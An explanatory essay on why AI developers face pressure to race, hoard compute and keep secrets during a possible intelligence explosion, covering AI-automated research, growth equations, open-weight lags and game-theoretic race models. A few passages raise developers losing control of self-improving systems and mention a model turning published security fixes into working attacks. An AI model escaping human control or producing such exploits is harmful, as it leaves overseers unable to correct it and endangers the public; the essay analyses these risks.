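# Racing incentives in an intelligence explosion: why AI developers are pushed to move fast, gather resources and withhold information

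## What an intelligence explosion is and who is competing

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration of AI progress in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, compressing years of advances into months or less. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in the 1960s. It became a practical concern in 2025 and 2026, as the companies that build the most capable models began handing much of their own engineering and research to those models.

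These frontier developers compete with one another, and the governments of the United States and China compete partly through them. A developer that expects an intelligence explosion has reasons to move fast, gather computing hardware and keep its discoveries to itself. Those reasons may hold even if it would prefer that everyone slow down.

### How developers build a model

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to turn input text into output text. A training program sets the weights to random values, then adjusts them repeatedly until the model does well at some task. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes two stages of this training. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text,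 and developers track its progress through the "loss", a measure of how well the model can compress the information in the text. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. At this stage models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants.

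Both stages use compute (computing hardware and time on it). A developer can therefore improve its models by using more compute or by getting more out of the compute it has. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gave rough estimates for both. The compute in notable frontier training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year. Improvements after pretraining, such as tools for the model to use, added perhaps another threefold gain a year, by an informal Anthropic estimate.

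People have to find those improvements. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) divides their work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses six finer categories from the research group Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. In practice, a researcher thinks of a change to the training method, and someone writes the code to try it and the tests to show whether it helps. Others look for bugs and unsafe behavior. The change reaches a core training run only if all of this goes right, and a failure at any step can hold up everything else.

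Until 2023, Anthropic's staff did this work much like programmers anywhere else. Then they began copying short pieces of code from chatbots. From 2025 they used agents, models that work through many steps on their own, editing files, running programs and checking the output. By mid-2026, agents were delegating hours of work to other agents. In one case Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the incident and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the two or three days Anthropic would normally expect.

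### The loop

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop usually called recursive self-improvement. As AI systems get better and faster at AI research, they enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems that enlarge it again.

The workforce could become very large because a developer can run as many copies of a model as its chips allow. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, while frontier companies employ thousands. OpenAI has enough compute to generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. In one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million, or anywhere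 from 2 million to 200 million if the tokens per working day are off by a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as today's systems do. It also doesn't account for the long waits if that many researchers had to share one company's chips for their experiments.

Older technologies also had feedback loops. Better chips, for example, run better chip-design software, but people still did most of the work in between. On this account, AI research may be different because AI systems take over a growing share of the tasks from people, so each improvement speeds up more of the process that produces the next one.

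The speed of the loop depends on where the improvements come from. Software gains include better algorithms, code and training data. If a developer finds a way to run its model with half the compute, it can run twice as many copies almost immediately. Other software gains arrive only with a new model, and a frontier training run can take three months or more. Hardware gains are far slower because manufacturing and construction cycles last years. Chan and colleagues therefore concentrate on an explosion driven by software alone, with the stock of chips roughly constant. They cite an estimate that software progress doubles the efficiency of training compute every four and a half months, or about sixfold a year, which is twice the rate in the 2025 figures above.

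None of this guarantees an explosion. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, experiments need compute, some tasks may be hard to automate, and some processes take a fixed amount of time. Each turn of the loop will come sooner than the last only if the workforce grows fast enough to make up for these obstacles.

### How far automation had gone by late 2026

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic approved and merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls that multiple "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. When it polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median respondent said they produced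 about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

Code is the easiest part of the job to hand over to AI, so a measure that also covers the rest of the work is more informative. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, tracks how much of the company's research and development AI performs. Chan and colleagues report that the share AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Yang Chen, writing for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives a starting figure of under 1% in February and explains that, for work in this category, a person gives high-level instructions and supervises while the AI does most of the work. None of the work Anthropic measured had become fully autonomous.

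The figures from OpenAI look similar. Before June 2026, the agents in its research organization logged less total working time than the people did. By mid-August, they logged 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Yet very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours required at least one human intervention. People still set the priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up or deploy a system.

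AI models do best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. In a more open-ended trial, agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do in about a week of work. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

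Choosing a research direction is harder to automate. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had chosen poorly, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate model, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. On another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Models are improving at this kind of judgment, but these results don't show that they have overtaken the researchers, because the 64% figure comes only from moments picked for a poor human choice.

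Nobody has shown that a full intelligence explosion is under way. Chan and colleagues judged that productivity gains had not reached the necessary threshold by September 2026, but that newer systems were probably approaching it. In November, the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Kelvin Chan and Kaitlyn Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. That speedup is still far too small to fit years of progress into months. The same month, Epoch AI (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on its own staff's tasks, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

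Speeding up one part of a process also tends to move the delay to another part. At Anthropic, agents now write code faster than people can review it, so review has become a bottleneck. Such delays make the trend hard to extrapolate. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, concludes that an explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out, and that the existing evidence is too limited for forecasting.

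### The competitors

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their strongest models and keep the weights private. They also use new models internally before releasing them, a practice called internal deployment, so rivals cannot easily tell how far ahead they are.

Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, compete largely with open-weight models, whose published weights anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by four months. If that is right, and if the developers of open models kept up their pace, a leading developer that stopped work for half a year would fall behind freely downloadable models.

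The American and Chinese governments regulate these companies, buy from them and worry about each other. Their stake is partly military. A state might use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in weapons research or cyber operations into a decisive one. Chan and colleagues warn that this prospect could give its rivals a motive to strike or threaten first.

### Terms from game theory

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each participant, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. For example, everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium because no driver gains by being the only one to switch to the left. Everyone driving on the left is also an equilibrium, so a game can have more than one.

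An equilibrium can also be bad for everyone in it. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each participant does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but if both refuse, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose two cafés on the same street must decide whether to open on Sundays. The numbers below show how well each owner does, counting profit and rest, with café A's result first.

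| | B closes on Sunday | B opens on Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| **A closes on Sunday** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A opens on Sunday** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by opening whether B closes (4 rather than 3) or opens (2 rather than 1). The same is true for B, so both open and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had stayed closed. A promise to close doesn't help by itself, because each owner gains by breaking it.

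An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. For example, a neighbor who enjoys a loud party at midnight keeps the rest of the building awake. Externalities do not require competition. A developer with no rivals might still take too little care if most of the damage from an accident would fall on the public.

Speed, compute and secrecy may work like Sunday opening for AI developers and their governments, in that each actor gains from them whatever the others do, even if all would prefer restraint. Whether they do depends largely on how much an actor would gain by racing while the others held back. If the 4 in the table were 2.5, opening alone would no longer be worth the lost day of rest. Each owner would then prefer to close if the other closed, and to open if the other opened. Staying closed would be an equilibrium, and the owners would need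 only good reason to believe each other. With the original 4, each owner is better off opening even when certain that the rival will close, so only an outside penalty or reward can keep both cafés shut.

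## Why self-improvement makes a small lead worth more

A developer's incentive to race depends on what it gains by being ahead. In most industries, a company three months ahead of its nearest rival sells a somewhat better product for three months. If AI systems do the research, the same lead may be worth far more, because a better system also builds its successor faster. A short growth equation shows when this happens.

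### The growth equation

Economists who study innovation have a standard equation for how research effort turns into progress, and Chan and colleagues apply it to AI. Let A stand for the quality of a developer's software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given stock of chips. Let E stand for the amount of research labor. The growth rate of A is then proportional to

E^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures the return to research labor. Doubling the labor multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is lower, the speedup is smaller because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of software quality divides the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve by 2^β.

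While people do the research, E depends on hiring. Once AI systems do all of it on a fixed stock of chips, E depends on A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many automated researchers. E is then proportional to A, and putting A in place of E gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A speeds research by enlarging the workforce and slows it by using up the easier ideas. The ratio r = λ/β shows which effect is larger. It is also the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input.

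If r is exactly 1, the developer must double its cumulative research to double its software again. It now has twice the workforce, so each doubling takes as long as the last. If r is below 1, the next doubling takes more than twice the cumulative research, but the workforce has only doubled, so progress slows down. If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the one before.

### Two developers three months apart

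Suppose two developers have the same chips and follow the same curve, but one is three months behind the other and neither copies from its rival. Each starts with software improving at a continuously compounded rate of 100% a year, which would make it about 2.7 times better after a year if the rate held.

When r = 1, the growth rate stays constant and A = e^t, where t is time in years. The leader's software is always e^0.25, or about 1.28, times as good as the follower's.

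For a case with r above 1, take λ = 1 and β = 2/3, so that r = 1.5. The growth rate is then A^(1/3), and solving the equation gives

A = (1 − t/3)^−3

As an example with r below 1, λ = 1 and β = 4/3 give r = 0.75, and the solution is A = (1 + t/3)^3. The table shows how many times better the leader's software is than the follower's in each case.

| Years since the leader started | r = 0.75 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
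|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 1.28 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 1.28 | 1.95 |
| 2.5 | 1.15 | 1.28 | 3.4 |
| 2.75 | 1.14 | 1.28 | 8 |

In the last column, the leader's software after two and a half years is 216 times as good as at the start, and the follower's is 64 times as good. Three months later, the figures are 1,728 and 216. The follower is still exactly three months behind, but the gap in capability has widened because both developers now make much more progress in three months.

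These numbers illustrate the formula and are not a forecast. With r = 1.5, the formula makes A infinite at year 3, so it must stop being accurate before then. If all the gains come from reducing the compute needed to run each automated researcher, a ratio of 8 means the leader can run eight times as many on the same chips, but it doesn't make any of them eight times as clever.

### Estimates of r

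If research effort and software efficiency both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, tried to measure both rates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They used the number of papers published in each field as a stand-in for research effort, and took the growth in software efficiency from existing estimates. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models.

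The estimates of r are very uncertain. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, but the intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so r could easily be below 1 in those fields. Paper counts also miss ideas that come from other fields. For example, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses "residual connections", which owe much to work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress for each field, so they had to assume that progress was steady.

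Ho and Whitfill also estimated r using only OpenAI's inputs. Each year from late 2022, the company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models roughly tripled. If compute counts for two thirds of research input and staff for one third, inputs grew slightly faster than output, so r is just under 1. This measure leaves out academic research, which OpenAI also draws on. Academic research has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise r. But if experiments need compute that is no longer growing, the effective return falls to about a third of its value, and all their estimates drop below 1.

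Chan and colleagues apply the estimates based on papers to a case where research is fully automated and no other bottleneck appears. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, as recent software progress suggests, nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth at today's pace takes about five weeks.

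On the same figures, a three-month lead becomes a bigger advantage as progress accelerates. At today's pace, software improves by two thirds of a doubling in three months, so the leading developer's software is about 1.6 times as good as its rival's. After 17 months on the accelerating curve, the last three months contain almost four doublings, so the leader's software is about 14 times as good.

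That result is only as reliable as the estimates of r. Chan and colleagues point out that these estimates come from years when compute was growing very fast. Some of the progress credited to better software may have depended on that growth, in which case r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. The estimates also mostly ignore improvements made after pretraining, and including those would raise r.

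*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) questions whether a single number for returns is enough. The standard equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The paper finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research a developer gets from each unit of compute on tasks that AI can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, huge numbers of automated researchers wait for people to finish the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the same small workforce is spread over more tasks. An explosion therefore needs a return above 1 on both, and the lower return determines its speed.

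Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability, using METR's data on how long a task AI models can complete. The estimate for efficiency is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, which varied all the inputs within their uncertainty. The result depended mostly on how fast efficiency improves, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the slowest fifth.

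*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Google DeepMind published in April 2025, reached a similar judgment from older data. It treats returns high enough for explosive growth as plausible but unproven, and recommends preparing for them. A developer deciding whether to race is in much the same position, since it can't count on its own lead growing or rule out that a rival's will.

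### Why the acceleration must end

The equation treats progress as continuous, as if each small improvement immediately helped produce the next. In practice, an AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can start work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that it determines how extreme an explosion can be.

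For A to become infinite by some date, the loop must go around infinitely many times before then. This is possible only if the rounds shorten quickly enough that their total length is finite. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose automated researchers need two years to double the speed of computer chips. On the new chips they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. All the rounds together take four years. But if every round takes at least, say, a month, there can be at most twelve a year. A can then grow faster than exponentially, but it can't become infinite by any fixed date, however much each round adds.

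Ord thinks such a minimum is likely. An AI agent can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but loops this fast improve only a small part of the system and soon stop producing gains. Better pretraining takes months, and a new chip manufacturing method can take decades. On this view, an explosion would start at the pace of human research and accelerate as machines take over and the rounds shorten. It would then settle into steady exponential growth at a much higher rate, and finally level off as the technology approaches some limit.

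A lead of a fixed length of time is worth more when progress is faster and less when it slows. If growth in the worked example settled at ten times its starting rate, the capability gap from the three-month lead would stop widening at a factor of about 12 (e^2.5). If both developers face the same limit, the follower would then close the gap as the leader approached that limit. A large lead in capability would therefore be temporary, and the leader would have to turn it into something more lasting while it existed.

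The limit may also come early. The philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2024 that believers in an intelligence explosion had not justified the sustained acceleration it requires, since ideas get harder to find, single bottlenecks can hold up a whole process and physical limits eventually stop growth. The equation already includes the first point, as β. The other two affect how long r could stay above 1, which past data can't settle. Chan and colleagues agree that r must eventually fall below 1, but nobody knows how much progress would come first. Ho and Whitfill add that economists designed the equation for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, whereas an explosion would multiply the number of researchers many times within a few years.

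### From a growing lead to a decisive advantage

The strongest motive for racing is the hope of gaining a decisive advantage, or the fear that a rival will. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that even a real lead would produce such an advantage.

A developer may need a large capability lead to dominate its rivals, because a system that could dominate today's systems might not dominate one that is only slightly worse than itself. Advocates of racing often write as if being first to cross some threshold would be enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine numbered levels of capability and suggest that level 30 might be decisive against level 15 but not against level 29. A three-month lead could amount to many levels on the accelerating curve, but might never exceed one or two on a slower one.

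The leader would also have to turn better software into power over other people, and much of that work is physical. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who study how general-purpose technologies such as electricity change military power. On their account, AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly, because armies need large numbers of drones and other weapons, and robotics has progressed too slowly for AI to build them fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects research to speed up most in fields such as mathematics and computer science, where reasoning and simulation can achieve a lot, and less in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. It also expects rapid industrial growth eventually. But if factories take years to build, a rival that is three months behind in software has time to catch up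 before they open.

Cyberattacks are the main exception, because they need no factories. But a rival some months behind can still do serious harm with them. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* carried a report that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had turned Firefox security fixes that were published but not yet sent to users into working attacks for six releases. A leader that wanted to dominate such a rival would have to protect its own systems as well as break into the rival's. Defenders can use AI too, but the people who must approve and install their fixes may slow them down.

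Finally, someone has to remain in control of the winning system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if the developer loses control, there may be no human winner. A very fast explosion makes a lead larger, but it also makes losing control more likely, because people have less time to find and correct faults in each generation before it builds the next.

### How quickly rivals catch up

The worked example assumed that the follower learned nothing from the leader, but real rivals do learn. Researchers change jobs and take their knowledge with them. Developers also train models on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, which requires only ordinary access to the stronger model. A state might also steal the weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that observers generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five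 would stop the best-resourced governments. They think it very unlikely that any quick fix would bring a company to level four or five within a few months.

Stealing the leader's weights would erase its lead at once, but perhaps only for a while. A thief with fewer chips could run fewer copies of the model, and would need skilled people to improve it. If the leader's next generation were only weeks away, the stolen model would soon be out of date. Distillation works only on models that outsiders can use, so a developer that keeps its best system for internal research is harder to copy.

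Nobody has measured these channels separately. The closest evidence is how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones, through any mix of copying and independent work. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted how many days before each major open model's release a publicly available closed model had first scored at least as well on a common index. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on December 1.

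Such a lag grows until the next open release. By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. An average over a longer period is therefore more informative than the figure on launch day. Epoch AI put the average at three months in October 2025, on an index that combines many benchmarks. The four-month lag mentioned earlier is its average on the same index from January 2026.

The gap looks wider on some other tests. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that the best open model matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier on cybersecurity tasks. A few months before that, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a gap of four to seven months with its own tests, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Public benchmarks may also understate the gap. *How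 far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months where the questions were public, but eight to ten where they were private. This may be because developers of open models tune them, deliberately or not, to tests they can see.

All these figures compare publicly available models. As Raschka notes, the closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the real lag could be longer. Up to late 2026, a lead in released models usually lasted between two and ten months. This doesn't show that leads are harmless, because the worked example also assumed a lag that stays constant in months. In an explosion, how far behind followers fall depends on whether they speed up along with the leader. If copying still took three months while the leader's software doubled every two weeks, the follower would always be six or seven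 doublings behind. If the follower's own AI systems also sped up its copying, the gap might stay close to what it is now.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express their doubts as payoffs like those of the two cafés. In the version they attribute to advocates of racing, each side gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. They cut the payoff when both race to 1, because a hurried race is dangerous, and the payoff for racing alone to 3, because a decisive advantage is less likely than advocates think. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice. Yet with these payoffs, a side that races never does worse than one that holds back. It gets the same 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. A side with even a slight doubt that its rival will hold back therefore still does better by racing. That changes only if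 racing alone is worth clearly less than 3, for instance because the racer expects rivals to copy its work within weeks or expects to lose control of its own systems.

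## Why each developer gains by taking less care

A developer decides how much care to take as well as whether to race. It chooses how many weeks to spend testing a model, how many people and chips to give to safety research, and how serious a fault must be to delay a release. Taking more care usually slows a developer down, and a delay hurts it more when a rival is close behind.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents a short mathematical model of this trade-off. Every team in the model wants to avoid a disaster, but competition can lead all of them to accept a large risk of one.

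### How the model works

Suppose n teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its system first. That system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

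A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, ranging from 0, when the team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. A team that drops every precaution adds 1 to its score. If μ is 10, that extra point will often be too little to overtake a more capable rival. If μ is 0.1, a team with no precautions beats any team that takes full care, even a much more capable one.

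We start with the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams are then in the same position, so we look for an equilibrium in which they all choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. We then consider what happens if one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε.

- The cut raises the team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, because the system works with probability s either way, and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − e. The expected gain is therefore ε × se/μ.
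- The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its system is now more likely to fail by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so se/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(en)

At any higher level of safety, each team would gain by taking slightly less care. If μ is at least en, the teams take complete care.

If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', a team with capability x chooses a level of care s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take less care. The most capable team still wins, because every team follows the same rule and their ranking stays the same. A disaster is most likely when all the teams are weak, since even the winner then takes little care.

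Finally, suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. The runner-up would then get at most s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win, so it gains by overtaking only if s is above Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, the most care it can take without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake, or complete care if Δ is larger than e.

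Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives the overall probability of disaster.

| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en), or 0 if μ ≥ en |
| Their own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nμ/((n+1)(en − e + 1)) if μ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)^n/((n+1)μ^n) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − μ/(e(n+1)) if μ < e; otherwise 1 − μ/(e(n+1)) + (μ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n+1)μ^n) |

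### More teams, more enmity, more information

Here are the formulas worked out for four races.

| Teams | e | μ | Risk, no information | Risk, private information | Risk, public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

With e = 1 and μ = 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk in every column. In the derivation for teams that know nothing, this happens because each of five teams is less likely to win and so has less to lose from a faulty system, while cutting safety still raises its chance of winning by as much as it would with two teams.

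The one exception is when teams know only their own capability and μ is large. Extra teams then make the race safer, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

Less enmity between teams always helps. With two teams and μ = 1, halving enmity (e) eliminates the risk when teams know nothing, and lowers it from 67% to 42% when they know everything. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

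More surprisingly, teams take the most care when they know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. Without that information, a team can't limit its corner-cutting to times when it is weak or a rival is close. The danger is often greatest when every team's capability is public, because even two very capable teams will take risks if they know they are evenly matched.

In the last row, however, public information is safer than private, because enmity is low and a leader takes more care when it knows that no rival is close. With e = 0.5, a leader that can see its rival's capability takes complete care once its own is at least 0.5 higher, which happens in a quarter of races. A team that knows only its own capability takes complete care only if that capability is at least 1.5, which no team can reach when μ = 1.

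Armstrong and colleagues defend the no-information case by arguing that teams know their resources but not how hard AI is to build. This argument was more plausible in 2013. A frontier developer now tests its own models constantly but can't see the models its rivals use internally, so the private-information case is probably the most realistic of the three.

### Who bears the cost of a disaster

In the race with five teams, e = 1 and no information, each team has a one-in-five chance of winning whether they all take complete care or all choose the equilibrium safety of 0.4. They are all worse off if they all choose 0.4, because each team's expected payoff falls from 0.2 to 0.08. But if one team went back to complete care while the others stayed at 0.4, it would win only about 3% of the time.

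All the danger in this example comes from competition. With e = 1, a losing team gets nothing whether the winner's system works or fails, so a disaster leaves it no worse off. But the public would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe, while the developer counts mainly the loss of its own prize. This externality would make even a developer with no rivals too careless.

Developers also create benefits that they can't collect, which has the opposite effect. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows how the two effects can balance for a firm without competitors. The firm's timing is best for society if the share of the harm it pays for equals the share of the benefits it collects as profit. For example, if consumers gain three dollars for every dollar of profit, the firm collects a quarter of the benefits and should be liable for a quarter of the harm. No company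 could pay a quarter of the cost of a disaster that killed millions of people, so liability alone is unlikely to balance the two effects for the worst outcomes.

A shared disaster can also remove the usual reason to wait. In investment theory, a firm should normally delay an irreversible project if failure would be very expensive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this advice fails when the disaster would hit everyone, because waiting doesn't protect the firm. The loss from the disaster counts equally against waiting and going ahead, so it cancels out when the firm compares them.

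*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that above a critical market size, firms race to build human-level AI even though building it has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that the firms would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." This reasoning holds fully only if a firm's own entry leaves the risk unchanged. If there are only a handful of frontier developers, each one probably does affect the risk.

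Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the pressure created by the externality from the pressure created by the contest for the prize. Gan models three developers, which divide their compute between research, safety and customers. In the basic scenario, taken from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. If they jointly chose the same share of compute for each to devote to research, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 6%.

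The difference comes from how much safety a developer demands in return for one more month of delay. Gan measures this in cumulative hazard, the sum of the risks in each month. Acting together, the developers would accept a month's delay that cut it by 0.25 percentage points. That is r, the monthly rate at which they discount later profits. A developer acting alone demands

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of developers, κ (kappa) measures how strongly an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The first term is Nr instead of r because each developer counts only one Nth of the hazard it adds. With three developers, this term is 0.75 points. The second term, which comes from the contest for the prize, is 7.5 points, so the total is about 8.3.

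The contest and the externality reinforce each other. Removing only the contest lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, and removing only the externality lowers it to 33%. The contest accounts for 65% of the gap between racing and coordination, averaged over the two orders in which the forces can be removed. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the contest's share is 44%.

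Gan set κ so that racing developers would put half their compute into research. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for developers who know the risk to race that fast. Developers who think the risk is much smaller could race just as fast with far less to win, so these percentages don't measure how strongly the prize motivates actual developers.

### How an intelligence explosion could change the race

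An intelligence explosion would probably raise e. If a small lead could grow into a decisive advantage, the losers might lose everything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the lead would become decisive, but developers' choices depend on what they themselves believe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials who can't accept falling behind a rival might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. In the model, a team with e above 1 would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, a case Armstrong and colleagues leave out.

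The effect on μ could go either way. If small leads grow into large gaps in capability, a leader can be careful and still stay ahead, which corresponds to a higher μ. But a team that skips a month of tests starts on the next generation a month sooner, and that gain grows too. If a reckless team can overtake a more capable one this way, μ is lower.

In the no-information and public-information cases, the risk depends on μ and e only through the ratio μ/e, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. If an intelligence explosion doubled enmity but left μ unchanged, the risk with public information for two teams that start with e = 0.5 and μ = 1 would rise from 42% to 67%.

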